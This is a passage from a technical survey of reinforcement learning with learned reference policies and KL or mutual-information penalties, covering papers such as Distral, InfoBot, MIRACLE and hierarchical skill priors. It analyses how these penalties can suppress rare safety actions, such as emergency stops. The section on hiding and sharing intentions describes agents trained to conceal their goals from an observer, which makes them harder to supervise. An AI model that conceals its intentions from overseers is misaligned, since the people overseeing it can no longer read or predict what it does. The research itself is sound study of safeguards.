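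*Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) proves that this behaviour produces consideration sets, in which people choose from only some of the available options and ignore the rest. In simple settings the chosen options are the ones that are best on their own, but in richer settings the set can be identified only by considering all the options together. The three-action example is one of the richer settings. C has the highest average payoff, 0.6 against 0.5 for A and B, yet it drops out at c = 0.5 because A and B together cover both tasks.

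A learned reference also corrects a weakness of the uniform one, which favours actions that are listed more than once. Suppose the designers list A twice under different names. With a uniform reference and c = 0.5, the agent's chance of taking either version of A in task 1 rises from 63% to 77%. With a learned reference, the chance doesn't change, because the two copies share A's old probability.

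Consideration sets depend on how often an action is needed as well as on its reward, which is a problem for safety. Suppose a robot meets a hazard in one situation out of a thousand. Stopping there is worth 5c more than going on, and stopping anywhere else greatly reduces the reward. With a fixed reference split evenly between stopping and going, the robot stops at 99.3% of hazards. With a learned reference, the growth factor of stopping is about 0.001·e⁵, or 0.15, so the optimal reference gives it zero probability and the robot never stops. The reward function is accurate, but the penalty removes the emergency response because it is needed so rarely. Stopping enters the reference only if it is worth over about 6.9c more than going on at a hazard.

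By contrast, refitting the reference can reinforce a fault common to all tasks. As in the single-task case of Distral, a rare but overrated action can become the usual one. Once the agent takes it in every task, the mutual information is zero, and so is the penalty.

Raising the penalty weight c also does not restore the caution of the starting policy π0. A very large c makes the agent copy π0 if the reference is fixed, but if the reference is learned, the agent adopts whichever single policy earns the most reward while ignoring s, and that policy may be nothing like π0.

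### The Bellman operator with a learned reference

In a task with many steps, an action also affects which states come next. Methods such as value iteration deal with this through a Bellman operator, a rule that takes an estimate V of the states' values and returns a better one. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, define one that optimizes the reference as well:

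(BV)(s) = max over π of E[ r(s,a) − c · ln(π(a|s)/π0(a)) + γ · V(s′) ], with π0(a) = Σ p(s) · π(a|s).

Here s′ is the next state and p is a fixed distribution over states. Because the learned reference π0 depends on the policy in every state, the new state values can't be computed separately, as they can with a fixed reference. Each application of B therefore needs its own run of the alternation, with r(s,a) plus the expected value of γV(s′) in place of the reward.

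Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that this inner alternation converges to an optimal policy if rewards and V are bounded and the initial policy gives every action positive probability. They also show that the shortfall from the optimum, averaged over the states and over M rounds, is at most c·ln n/M when the initial policy is uniform over n actions. With five actions and c = 1, this average is at most about 0.016 after a hundred rounds.

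The bound applies to the value of the objective, and the reference can take much longer to settle. In the three-action example with c = 2 and a uniform start, the objective is within 0.01 of its maximum after 100 rounds, but π0 still gives A and B a combined probability of 23%. That probability takes about 280 rounds to fall to 1%. If a designer stops when the objective levels off, the reference may still include actions whose probability is falling toward zero, or a rare action whose probability has only begun to rise.

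No one has proved that applying B repeatedly leads to a single set of values. The usual proofs for value iteration treat states one at a time. Tishby and Polani had seen convergence in grid worlds, and Leibfried and Grau-Moya checked it on a 16×16 grid. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, with a reward of −1 per step, a reward of 9 at a goal in the bottom left corner, and a discount factor of 0.9. The procedure reached their stopping criterion, which was that no state's value changed by more than 0.005 between iterations. Under a strong penalty, a uniform reference gave the values of acting at random, while the learned reference gave the values of the best policy that ignores position. On this grid, such a policy would mix moves to the left with moves down.

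A reference that ignores the state can also assign probability to actions that are impossible or forbidden in some states. Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras address this problem for route planning in *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints*, where the permitted moves differ from cell to cell and exclude moves toward an obstacle. In each state, they multiply the average probabilities by e¹⁰⁰ for permitted actions and e⁻¹⁰⁰ for the others, then renormalize. They apply these factors after every refit, so the agent's behaviour cannot weaken them. The learned reference therefore keeps a fixed component, but designers have to specify the forbidden actions.

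### When the agent's behaviour decides which states it meets

The convergence proof depends on p staying fixed, but an agent influences which states it visits, so the state frequencies in the average change whenever the policy does. Designers can keep p fixed, as Tishby and Polani proposed, but then the average describes a mixture of states that the agent may never encounter, and the penalty is no longer the mutual information between the states the agent visits and the actions it takes.

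The alternative is to average over the states the agent visits. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019), in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, show that the best reference for a given policy is still the marginal, provided that later visits are weighted less, according to the discount factor. The best policy for a given reference is still the exponential reweighting. Each step of the alternation therefore has an exact solution, but the alternation is no longer guaranteed to reach the overall optimum. Gottwald and Braun make a similar point about systems that pass a decision through several stages, where the result can depend on the starting point.

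Several outcomes are possible when an agent needs an action in one state that it uses nowhere else. If the agent spends a tenth of its time in that state, the reference gives the action a probability of 0.1, and the penalty for taking it is 2.3c. If it spends a hundredth of its time there, the penalty is 4.6c. The penalty falls as visits become more frequent, so an agent that seldom visits has a reason to stay away. Both frequent and rare visits can therefore sustain themselves, and early habits may decide which pattern training settles into. This is awkward for a safeguard, because the final reference then depends on accidents of training.

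### Q-learning with a running average

Grau-Moya and colleagues built a practical algorithm around the moving reference. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience, and their version updates π0 at every step as well:

π0(a) ← (1 − η) · π0(a) + η · π(a|s).

For a small η, this is a running average of the policy over recently visited states. The agent uses the learned π0 to compute the soft value of the next state. It also occasionally explores by drawing an action from π0, rather than uniformly at random as an ordinary Q-learning agent does. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that the average is a biased estimate of the optimal reference because it gives all visits equal weight instead of discounting later ones.

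In a corridor of 3×20 cells with the goal at the right-hand end, the method learned faster than plain Q-learning and than soft Q-learning with a uniform reference. Nearly every step should go right, so the average behaviour is a good reference. A second grid of 8×8 cells required a move to the left exactly once. The method did about as well as the others on this grid, so in this mild case the penalty did not suppress the rare but necessary action.

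The larger test used 19 Atari games, with 50 million steps of play for each. Scores were scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 100. By the end, the learned reference's median score across games was about 30% higher than soft Q-learning's and 50% higher than that of a deep Q-network, the standard method without a penalty. It matched soft Q-learning's final level in about half the steps. When the best saved version of each agent was compared, the learned reference scored highest in 11 games, soft Q-learning in 5 and the deep Q-network in 3. The gains were uneven across games. In *Up'n Down* the learned reference scored 394 and soft Q-learning 231, but in *Alien* the learned reference scored only 40, while the deep Q-network scored 102.

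Better exploration explains only part of the gain. On eight of the games, Grau-Moya and colleagues let soft Q-learning explore with its own average behaviour too. This closed only a small part of the gap, which suggests that the changed penalty is the main cause.

The experiments provide little evidence about lasting restraint, because the algorithm deliberately relaxes it. In the grid worlds, c shrinks steadily, so the agent ends up close to an ordinary Q-learner. In the Atari games, c varies with the error of the value estimates, and in most games the values came to influence the policy more than the reference did. Grau-Moya and colleagues also describe a possible failure in which an action is essential once but heavily penalized everywhere else, so π0 may give it so little probability that the agent never tries it. They suggest mixing some uniform exploration back in.

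### Robots with continuous actions

Leibfried and Grau-Moya extended the approach to simulated robots, whose actions are continuous, such as the forces applied at the joints. Their algorithm, MIRACLE, adds a learned reference to soft actor-critic, in which one network chooses actions and others estimate values. Soft actor-critic in effect uses a fixed uniform reference. The two implementations were otherwise identical, so comparing them isolates the effect of learning the reference.

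A fixed p makes no sense for such robots, because most combinations of positions and speeds never occur. MIRACLE instead trains a network to predict the actions in a store of recent experience. This store holds between 1,000 and 50,000 steps, depending on the robot, while the store used for the rest of the training holds up to a million. The reference therefore mostly reflects the agent's recent behaviour rather than its early behaviour.

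The experiments ran each algorithm ten times in each of eight environments, with a penalty weight equivalent to c = 0.1. MIRACLE consistently earned more reward than soft actor-critic in the simpler environments. Results were mixed in the harder ones, where the largest improvement was for Ant, a four-legged walker. MIRACLE was clearly ahead in five of the eight environments when each algorithm was scored by the best 100-episode average it had reached so far. That measure ignores any later decline, and one of the ten Ant runs began to deteriorate badly after 800,000 to 900,000 steps. Leibfried and Grau-Moya explain that a learned reference may not always help because it favours actions close to past ones, which can differ from the actions that optimization would otherwise find.

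### A changing environment

*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) gives the most direct evidence of how the penalty affects behaviour. Wu and Sims designed their algorithm as a model of human limits. Its reference is a running average of the actions the agent took, and the penalty subtracts c·ln(π(a|s)/π0(a)) from each step's reward. They tested penalty weights from 0 to 5 in two grid worlds, a frozen lake where falling into a hole loses the agent 10 points and a clifftop path where a fall loses it 100. In both, agents with lower mutual information earned lower returns.

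Wu and Sims then trained agents on 20 maps in a row, with 100 episodes on each, moving the holes or adding deadly monsters between maps. When the map changed, performance dropped more for agents with a smaller penalty, because they had adapted closely to the old map. With the largest penalties, agents sometimes did better just after a switch than just before it, though Wu and Sims attribute this to slow, unfinished learning.

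The larger penalty also lowered the agents' final return on each map. A good return in these worlds depends on acting precisely beside a hole or cliff edge, and a penalty on mutual information discourages such local adjustments. The experiment leaves open how much of the loss came from falls and how much from longer routes, because both reduce the return.

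## Default policies that are denied part of the information

A reference policy that ignores the state is too crude for a walking robot, because the right force on a joint depends on where the legs are. But a reference that receives everything the agent receives can copy the agent, and the penalty then vanishes, as it does when Distral has only one task. Galashov and colleagues therefore give their reference, or default policy, only part of the agent's information, such as the joint angles but not the goal. They call this information asymmetry.

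The reference policy's inputs determine which habits it can learn. With no inputs, it can learn only how often the agent takes each action. It can learn from past actions that one step forward usually follows another, and it can learn a gait from body sensors.

### An average over histories that look alike

A policy that lacks some information may do better if it can remember the past, so the policies here depend on the history xₜ, meaning all states and actions up to the current state. Let vₜ be the visible part of the history, which the reference receives, and hₜ the hidden rest. The objective is

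J(π, π0) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − c · KL(π(·|xₜ)‖π0(·|vₜ)) ) ].

For a given agent, the best reference is again an average of the agent's behaviour:

π0(a|v) = Σ d(x) · π(a|x) / Σ d(x).

Both sums run over the histories x whose visible part is v, and d(x) is the discounted frequency with which the agent encounters x. The reference receives the same input, v, for all of these histories, so it learns what the agent does across all of them.

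Suppose that a four-legged robot can only veer left, go straight or veer right, and that the reference receives only its joint angles. Among 100 equally frequent histories with the same joint angles, a target hidden from the reference makes the robot veer left in 20, go straight in 70 and veer right in 10. The fitted reference therefore gives these actions probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%. If the robot's policy chooses the correct action with certainty, it incurs a penalty of 0.36c for going straight, 1.6c for veering left and 2.3c for veering right, where c is the weight on the KL penalty. The rarer the action, the larger the penalty.

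### A charge for using hidden information

The derivation in the previous section, which split the penalty into mutual information and a remainder, also works separately for each value of v. With m(a|v) as the agent's average behaviour given v, the expected divergence is

E[KL(π‖π0)] = I(h; a | v) + E[KL(m‖π0)].

The first term is the conditional mutual information between the hidden information and the action, given what the reference receives. In the robot example it is 0.80 nats. The second term is never negative, so the KL penalty is at least c times the conditional mutual information, with equality when the reference fits perfectly.

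The KL term therefore penalizes the agent for letting information hidden from the default policy π0 influence its actions, whether or not the result is harmful. Galashov and colleagues note that, because π0 is learned alongside π, their objective "does not favor any particular behavior a priori". It only encourages the agent to act similarly in situations where π0 receives similar information.

This can penalize caution more than damage. Suppose a robot stops whenever its camera shows a person in the way, which happens in 2% of steps. If the reference receives only joint angles, it gives stopping a probability of about 2%, so each stop incurs a penalty of 3.9c. If the same robot stamps hard enough to crack the floor at every step, whatever its goal, the fitted reference predicts the stamping and the penalty for it is zero. Giving the reference the camera image would remove the penalty for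 stopping, but also the penalty for any harmful response to the image.

When only the goal is hidden from the reference, the total penalty has a low upper bound. Suppose an agent has one of K equally likely goals, and the reference receives the full history of states and actions. By the chain rule for mutual information, the expected divergence summed over a run equals the mutual information between the goal and the run, which cannot exceed ln K. With three goals, the average penalty for a run is therefore at most 1.1c, whatever the agent does. Once the agent's movements have revealed the goal, the reference can predict its remaining actions.

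The event bound from the first section gives little protection here. Tirumala and colleagues note that the best reference for several tasks behaves as if it picked a task at random and then followed that task's policy. With three equally likely tasks, an event that one task policy causes in 30% of its runs has a probability of at least 10% under the reference. Hiding more information than the goal from the reference can raise the upper bound on the penalty, but the reference is still an average of the agent's behavior.

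### Training the agent and the reference together

Galashov and colleagues train three networks at once: the agent, the reference and a critic, which estimates the value of each action. One pass of their basic actor-critic loop has four steps:

1. The agent acts for a short stretch, and the algorithm records the states, actions and rewards.
2. At each recorded step, it computes the KL divergence between the agent and the reference.
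3. It adds up the rewards minus c times the divergences, plus the critic's estimate of what follows the stretch. The critic learns to predict this total.
4. It updates the agent to raise the critic's value minus c times the divergence, and updates the reference to lower the divergence.

For the simulated robots, the algorithm samples stretches of past experience from a replay buffer and corrects for the difference between the older policies that generated them and the current one. It also penalizes the agent for diverging from a slightly outdated copy of the reference policy, which makes training more stable.

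The penalty weights were small compared with the rewards. In one task, a four-legged robot earned 60 points for reaching the right target, and the penalty weight c was 0.006. Ignoring discounting, one success therefore offset the penalty for diverging from the default policy by 10,000 nats. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to raise an event's probability from one in a million to three in four. At these settings, the penalty could guide the search for a solution but could hardly make the agent give up a rewarding one.

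### Three bodies, sparse and dense rewards

The main experiments used three simulated bodies. In tasks with sparse rewards, the agent received a reward only when it succeeded, for example by reaching a target, pushing a box onto a target or collecting an apple in a maze. In tasks with dense rewards, it received a reward at every step, for example for keeping to a set speed. The baseline was the same agent with an entropy bonus instead of a learned reference. Each experiment used five random seeds.

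| Body | Degrees of freedom | Sparse rewards | Dense rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping ball | 3 | Little difference | Not reported |
| Quadruped | 12 | Large speed-up | Little or no gain |
| Humanoid | 28 | Large speed-up | Early gain on one task, then slower learning |

A reference policy that received only body-sensor data gave the largest gains in most tasks, and it helped more as the tasks became harder to solve by chance. When the quadruped had to find one of several targets, the baseline's performance fell sharply as the number of targets grew, while the agent with the body-only reference still solved the task reliably. Galashov and colleagues suggest that the reference quickly learns to walk, which helps the agent explore.

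The baseline was tuned for each task first, and the reference's settings were then tuned on top of the best baseline. This gave the learned reference an extra round of tuning, which could account for some of the smaller gains.

With dense rewards, the agent learned quickly from the reward itself, and the reference policy lagged behind. The humanoid learned to stand before it learned to walk to its target, and the KL penalty may have slowed learning to walk. On this task, reducing the penalty's influence over the course of training worked better than keeping the penalty constant or using no reference policy.

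Galashov and colleagues also plotted the divergence as a quadruped walked from target to target. It was low between targets and spiked near each one, where the robot had to stop and turn. As the mutual-information account predicts, the divergence rose when the hidden goal mattered.

A reference trained on one task also helped with another, in which the quadruped had to push a box onto one of two targets and then walk to the other. A reference trained on walking to targets sped up learning, one trained on pushing boxes helped more, and a box-pushing reference that also received the box's position helped most. With this last reference, the agent no longer got stuck collecting the 10 points for the walk while ignoring the box. Such a reference, once frozen, can restrain the agent again, but it favours behaviour that earned reward in the earlier task.

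On the moving-target task, using an old copy of the agent as the reference, replaced every 100 updates, helped somewhat, but the body-only reference did better. Much of the benefit therefore came from withholding information, not only from slowing the agent's changes. A pretrained reference also clearly beat the baseline, as did a pretrained expert with full information, though such an expert is available only if someone has already solved the task.

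Reversing the divergence to KL(π0‖π) made no significant difference to learning, but it would reduce safety by giving much weaker protection against new behaviour. Suppose the agent starts from π0, moves 18% of its probability onto an action that π0 never takes, and scales down everything else equally. The usual divergence, KL(π‖π0), is then infinite, while the reversed one is only 0.2 nats.

### A useful set of actions from 648

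Galashov and colleagues also tested learned references on DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person 3D tasks that includes navigation, laser tag and following instructions. Researchers usually give agents nine hand-picked actions, with more for moving forward than backward. Here the agent had 648 combinations of moving, turning, looking and firing.

The baseline used a uniform reference over all 648 actions. Three learned references received different inputs: the current image and previous action, only the past actions, or nothing. All three beat the uniform reference, and the one with only past actions did slightly worse than the other two. Even the reference with no input, which gave the same action probabilities in every state, helped considerably.

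That list became steadily less uniform during training, eventually assigning about 70% of its probability to moving forward and 10% to moving backward. Turning right also became more likely than turning left. Always turning the same way at a junction is a simple way to follow walls, which keeps an agent from going in circles. Looking up and looking down remained equally likely because neither was useful.

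When the agent could choose only from the nine hand-picked actions, the learned references brought no gain. The learned reference had apparently captured part of what people had built into the short list. The short list is still a stricter restraint, because it rules out every other action regardless of the reward, while the learned reference penalizes an action only until the agent finds a frequent use for it.

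### Choosing what to hide

Tirumala and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the earlier one, examined the choice of inputs more closely. Their first experiments used flat reference policies, each a single network without separate levels for skills and plans. In the main task, a four-legged robot had to push a box onto one target and walk to another. It earned 10 points for each part and a 50-point bonus for completing both. Most agents could easily get stuck doing only the walk, the easier part, and never discover the reward for moving the box.

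The reference that received body sensors and the box's position learned fastest. To see why, Tirumala and colleagues let several references control the robot by themselves. Each reproduced the behavior it could predict from its inputs. With body sensors alone, the robot wandered around the arena. Adding the box's position made it go to the box and push it, while adding the targets' positions instead made it walk towards the targets.

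No choice of inputs is best for every purpose. Tirumala and colleagues note that if touching the box lost points in a later task, the reference that walked to targets might work better than the one that pushed the box. A habit that was harmless in the original tasks could do harm in a new one, and the KL penalty would still discourage the agent from departing from it.

In three other tasks, references with partial information again did better than references with full information, and both kinds did better than no reference. References given only body-sensor data tended to work best when the task was only to move around. A humanoid following a moving target showed the same spikes in divergence as the quadruped, each time a new target appeared.

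A designer can also restrict a reference through its architecture. In another experiment, a moving point had to visit four targets in sequences where the next target depended probabilistically on the last two. A reference without memory learned to travel between targets but chose the next one roughly evenly. A reference with memory also learned the pattern. Tirumala and colleagues then gave both a task that rewarded one sequence typical of the training pattern. Acting alone, the reference with memory scored 82 on average and the one without memory scored 34, even though the one without memory received an extra signal about its progress. New agents that started from the reference with memory also learned faster.

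*Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues, 2022) describes the choice of what to hide as a trade-off and proves a theorem about each side. The more variables a reference depends on, the more closely it can match the agent's behaviour. But with more variables, the distribution of its inputs can also differ more between old and new tasks, so what it learned may not carry over. The method gives the reference the whole history and learns a mask that reduces most inputs to little or nothing, so designers no longer have to choose the hidden information by intuition. For safety, this means one less thing is fixed in advance, since training now determines both the reference and what it depends on.

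Developers of language models have used a similar asymmetry for a different purpose. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a teacher and a student share one network, but only the teacher receives extra helpful information. The teacher maximizes reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the student, which therefore plays the role of π0. The student learns from the teacher's outputs. The student is the final product and has to work without the extra information, whereas in the robot experiments the final product was the better-informed agent.

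It is a problem if the student copies decisions it has no basis for. *DAPD* (2026) traces a failure of a related method to this. The teacher's predictions depend partly on an answer that the student cannot see, and training encourages the student to be as confident as the teacher without that evidence. Comparing two distributions that were both conditioned on the full answer reduced the problem and preserved performance.

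### InfoBot: a penalty on goal information

Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, start from the same conditional mutual information, with the goal as the hidden part. Their reference is the agent's policy averaged over goals. Computing that average is hard when there are many goals, so they split the agent into two networks. An encoder turns the state and goal into a random code Z, and a decoder chooses the action from the state and the code. The agent then pays for the information in the code:

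I(action; goal | state) ≤ I(Z; goal | state) ≤ E[KL(encoder‖q)].

The first inequality holds because the goal can affect the action only through the code. The second is the bound derived above, with q as a reference distribution over codes. Goyal and colleagues fix q as a standard normal distribution but note that it could also be learned.

A fixed q constrains only the codes, so it is not equivalent to a fixed reference policy. The decoder, which is trained on reward, determines what the agent does with each code. The agent can match q exactly, and so incur no penalty, while still behaving in whatever way the decoder has learned, as long as the behaviour doesn't depend on the goal.

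The penalty helped agents cope with larger environments. In one test, agents learned to find an object in a grid of nine small rooms and then had to do so in larger rooms. InfoBot succeeded in 81% of attempts at the middle size and 61% at the largest, compared with 56% and 36% for a standard agent. The same two-network design without the penalty succeeded in only 44% and 24%, so the architecture doesn't explain the gain. In another test, agents trained on mazes of two rooms had to cross ten small ones. InfoBot solved nearly all of these mazes, while the standard agent solved fewer than half. InfoBot had learned to follow walls, which works in mazes of any size. Goyal and colleagues report the best of five penalty weights for each environment, so InfoBot's figures are somewhat favourable.

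InfoBot then used the same divergence as a reward. It defines decision states as those where the goal strongly affects the agent's action, such as the junction of a T-shaped maze. With the encoder frozen, it trained a new agent with a bonus that was proportional to the divergence and shrank as the agent revisited a state. In mazes with five rooms, this agent succeeded 85% of the time. An agent with a curiosity bonus succeeded 54% of the time, and one with a bonus only for rarely visited states never succeeded. In mazes with three rooms, both of these agents succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 90% for InfoBot.

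An agent departs from the reference where its choice matters for the goal, and it may need to visit those places to do its job. Designers can penalize these departures in one phase of training and reward them in the next, so the size of a departure does not measure danger.

### Hiding and sharing intentions

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, used the penalty to control what an agent's actions reveal to an observer. The mutual information between goal and action limits how much the observer can learn about the agent's goal by watching it act. Subtracting it from the reward trains the agent to hide its goal, and adding it trains the agent to reveal it. In their tests of both versions, an agent called Alice knew the goal, and another called Bob had to infer it from Alice's movements. Alice trained alone,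 without a model of Bob.

In a 5×5 grid, the goal was in either the top left or the top right corner. With the bonus, Alice moved towards the correct side from the first step. With the penalty, she went straight up for as long as she could before turning, a route that took no more steps. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she revealed it.

In a second game, Alice had to walk further to hide which door was correct. She could take a key that fitted only that door or a more distant master key that opened both. Without regularization, or with the bonus, she always took the shortest route. Bob started closer to the doors and beat or tied her in nearly every run. When Strouse and colleagues trained her with the penalty from different initializations, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of them. Bob then beat or tied her much less than half the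 time.

Strouse and colleagues observe that Distral explored only the sign that hides the goal, because its aim was transfer between tasks. Galashov and colleagues and InfoBot also use that sign in training. The penalty that produces reusable habits can therefore also make an agent's goal harder to read. This matters for supervision, since Strouse and colleagues suggest that agents trained to share their intentions would be easier for people to understand and predict, particularly when the reward differs from what the designers wanted. An agent trained with the usual penalty instead gains by delaying the actions that would reveal its goal, and in the key game Alice gave up reward to do so.

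## Hierarchical behaviour priors and skill transfer

Most of the robot references in the previous section modelled each joint force with a single Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. A single Gaussian fits badly when designers hide the goal from the reference. Tirumala and colleagues give the example of an agent that goes left (action −1) or right (action +1) depending on a light that the reference cannot observe. The best single Gaussian covers both choices by centring on 0, which is never a good action.

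Suppose both directions are equally common and the agent's actions scatter around −1 or +1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The fitted Gaussian then gives 38% of its probability to actions between −0.5 and 0.5, which the agent practically never takes. The agent's divergence from this reference is 2.3 nats. A reference that mixes two narrow Gaussians gives those middle actions a probability of less than one in a million, and the divergence falls to ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

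A policy with two levels can represent such mixtures. The high level picks a latent command z, a list of numbers with no preset meaning, and the low level turns the command and the current situation into movement. Agent and reference each have both levels:

π(a,z|x) = πᴴ(z|x) · πᴸ(a|z,x) and π0(a,z|x) = π0ᴴ(z|x) · π0ᴸ(a|z,x),

where x is the history, now including earlier commands.

### Splitting the penalty between the levels

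The original penalty compares π(a|x) with π0(a|x), and computing either means adding up every command that could have led to the action. With continuous commands there is usually no formula for that sum. Tirumala, Noh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL*, therefore penalize the divergence between the joint distributions of command and action. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so one can split this joint divergence in two ways:

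joint KL = KL(πᴴ(z|x)‖π0ᴴ(z|x)) + E[ KL(πᴸ(a|z,x)‖π0ᴸ(a|z,x)) ]

joint KL = KL(π(a|x)‖π0(a|x)) + E[ KL(π(z|a,x)‖π0(z|a,x)) ].

The last term in the lower line is never negative. Dropping it gives the bound

KL(π(a|x)‖π0(a|x)) ≤ KL(πᴴ(z|x)‖π0ᴴ(z|x)) + E[ KL(πᴸ(a|z,x)‖π0ᴸ(a|z,x)) ].

The dropped term measures how much the two policies differ in which command probably produced a given action. If two commands produce the same movement, an agent that prefers one of them is penalized for a difference that doesn't affect its movement. The split penalty is therefore never smaller than the penalty on actions alone, and the event bound from the first section still holds when the split penalty is used in its place.

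What each term restrains depends on how designers treat the low level.

| Low level | High-level term | Low-level term |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for agent and reference, both learning | Charges for unusual commands | Charges for carrying out a command differently from the reference, which follows the agent |
| Shared and still learning | Charges for unusual commands | Always zero, though movements can change |
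| Shared and frozen | Charges for unusual commands | Always zero, and no command changes its effect |
| Reference's frozen, agent's separate and learning | Charges for unusual commands | Charges for new movements, against a fixed standard |

Sharing the low level reduces the number of parameters to train and lets a new agent use old skills immediately. But while the shared low level is still learning, training on reward can change what a command does without increasing the KL penalty, as with InfoBot's decoder. In many of the experiments, the high-level prior π0ᴴ was a fixed standard normal distribution. Shifting the mean of one component of the command by m standard deviations then adds m²/2 nats to the KL divergence, so a shift of two standard deviations adds 2 nats.

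### Learning speed

Tirumala and colleagues tested the two-level design in 2019 on three simulated bodies: a rolling ball with 2 actuators, a four-legged "ant" with 8 and a quadruped with 12. The agents had to go to one of three targets or push boxes onto targets. The reward was usually 60 points for succeeding within 400 steps and nothing otherwise. The hierarchical agent was compared with a baseline that had only an entropy bonus and one that had a flat learned reference, which received the same information as the hierarchical agent's low level.

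Both hierarchical and flat learned references sped up learning considerably. The hierarchical ones matched or outperformed the flat one, with the largest gap on the hardest task, which had two boxes and two targets. The 2020 follow-up found the same pattern.

On a box-pushing task the agent's average divergence was 2.64 nats from a hierarchical reference and 11.35 from a flat one. The 2019 paper reports these figures for the version with three targets, but the 2020 paper reports them for the version with one. The gap fits the left-or-right example. Tirumala and colleagues also plotted actions that clustered around several values, which the flat reference represented as one broad curve. In the 2020 paper, making successive commands resemble one another worked worse than drawing them independently.

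In several tests hierarchy added little or nothing. In the task of visiting four targets in a typical order, references acting alone scored as follows:

| Reference | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 81 | 44 |
| Flat | 82 | 34 |

Memory in the reference policy mattered far more than hierarchy. With the ant instead of the simple moving point, hierarchy gave no overall advantage, and among reference policies without memory, the flat one transferred faster. Tirumala and colleagues conclude that a policy can produce hierarchically structured behaviour without a hierarchical design. In a 2019 side experiment with a humanoid walking in set directions, a reference policy with latent commands also helped less than two flat ones.

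### New tasks and new bodies

To transfer skills to a new task, Tirumala and colleagues froze both levels of the reference, shared its low level with the agent, and trained only a new high level. Agents that had learned to push a box to one target learned faster with three targets. Agents that had pushed two boxes to targets learned faster to bring two boxes together. The hierarchical references beat the flat one in both cases. In the 2020 version of the second test, the flat reference slowed learning, but some of the five flat references had turned out poorly in the original training. Results improved once Tirumala and colleagues discarded these, so part of the difference came from how reliably each reference trained.

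The flat reference did about as well as the hierarchical one when agents moved from a task that required either a box push or a walk to one that required both. Tirumala and colleagues suggest that ready-made skills help early in training but matter less when training is long, while a fixed low level cannot adapt. Hierarchical transfer succeeded only if the low level received information about the box and the penalty on commands was kept. Otherwise, agents usually got stuck doing only the walk.

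The drawback of freezing the low level was clearer when the ant had to cross a gap in a corridor. The ant had learned to walk to targets, which was enough to cross short gaps but not long ones. An agent restricted to the frozen low level never learned to cross them all, while an agent with its own low level, penalized for departing from the old one, learned to jump gaps of every length. Freezing also limited the humanoid. Its frozen walking skills, driven by a new high level, did not work well for reaching targets, perhaps because they could not easily produce the necessary turns. The same learned references greatly sped up learning when they were used only as a penalty.

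One can also keep the high level and replace the body. Tirumala and colleagues froze the ant's high-level policy and high-level reference and trained a new low level for the quadruped, which saw its surroundings through a camera. This worked best when the new low level received both the task reward and the penalty on commands. In a grid world where one body had to repeat an action eight times to move one square, the agents solved the task only when they had both a transferred high level and this penalty. This combination worked because the penalty gave the agent feedback long before it earned a reward. A map of the penalty showed that it varied from square to square in a way that pointed the agent towards the goal.

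### Movement style or choice of goal

A frozen, shared low-level controller restricts movement style much more than the choice of goal. If none of its commands produced a long jump, no reward could teach the ant to jump far. The KL penalty only discourages some choices among the available movements, and in these experiments it was weak. The default penalty weight in 2020 was 0.001. An agent that shifted one number of its command by five standard deviations at each of 400 steps would accumulate a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, ignoring discounting, but lose only 5 points, compared with the 60 points given for success on most box-pushing tasks.

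Freezing the low level therefore guards against harm that requires a new movement, but does little to prevent harm that ordinary movements can cause. A robot that can push a box onto a target can also push it into a doorway. Freezing also doesn't fully guarantee the style of movement. Under the reference, the low level almost never received commands five standard deviations from the average, so it may respond to one with a movement that nobody has seen.

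The line between style and goal also depends on what information the low level receives. Tirumala and colleagues sent random commands to different low levels and saw the same behaviours as in their flat references. The low level with only body sensors wandered, while the one that received the box's position pushed the box. Freezing a low level that pushes the box preserves that tendency as well as a gait, though a new high level can work against it.

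As with a frozen flat reference, freezing both levels keeps the probability q of a bad event under the reference constant, though the skills still reflect the earlier reward. Designers can estimate q before the new task begins by running the reference on its own.

Replacing the body reverses the arrangement, since the commands keep their old pattern while the movements can change. This does not guarantee the choice of goal either, because a command's meaning depends entirely on the low level that carries it out, and the new low level learns from the new body's rewards.

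### Skills from logged behaviour

Skills can also be learned from recordings that have no rewards or task labels, as Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020) show in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*. Their method, SPiRL, cuts the recordings into action sequences of a fixed length and trains an encoder to compress each sequence into a command and a decoder to reconstruct it. A third network, the skill prior, learns to predict which commands the recorded behaviour would use in the current state. For example, if a robot is holding a kettle, the prior might assign a high probability to lifting it and a low probability to sweeping.

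On a new task, the decoder and skill prior stay fixed, and a new high-level policy chooses one command per sequence. The policy is penalized for departing from the skill prior. Pertsch and colleagues used 85,000 recorded runs through small mazes, 37,000 block-stacking runs and 400 runs in which people steered a robot arm around a kitchen. The new tasks were a larger maze, higher stacks and an unseen sequence of kitchen jobs. Agents with the skills but no skill prior did not perform well, and neither did agents with a prior over single actions.

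SPiRL can also adjust the penalty weight automatically to aim for a chosen divergence per skill. This comes closer than a constant weight to fixing the budget in the event bound, but the budget still grows with every skill. At 1 nat per skill, 14 skills give enough budget for an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference to become certain. The quality of the reference depends on the recordings, because the skill prior learns to cover all the behaviour recorded in a situation, including any accidents.

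Parrot, which Singh, Liu and colleagues introduced in the same year, learns from earlier data without a two-level hierarchy. Salter and colleagues note that it represents several distinct choices with a flow, an invertible map that turns simple noise into actions. The new agent chooses the noise and can still produce any action because the map is invertible. Parrot therefore makes familiar behaviour easy but still allows unfamiliar movements, which a frozen low level can rule out.

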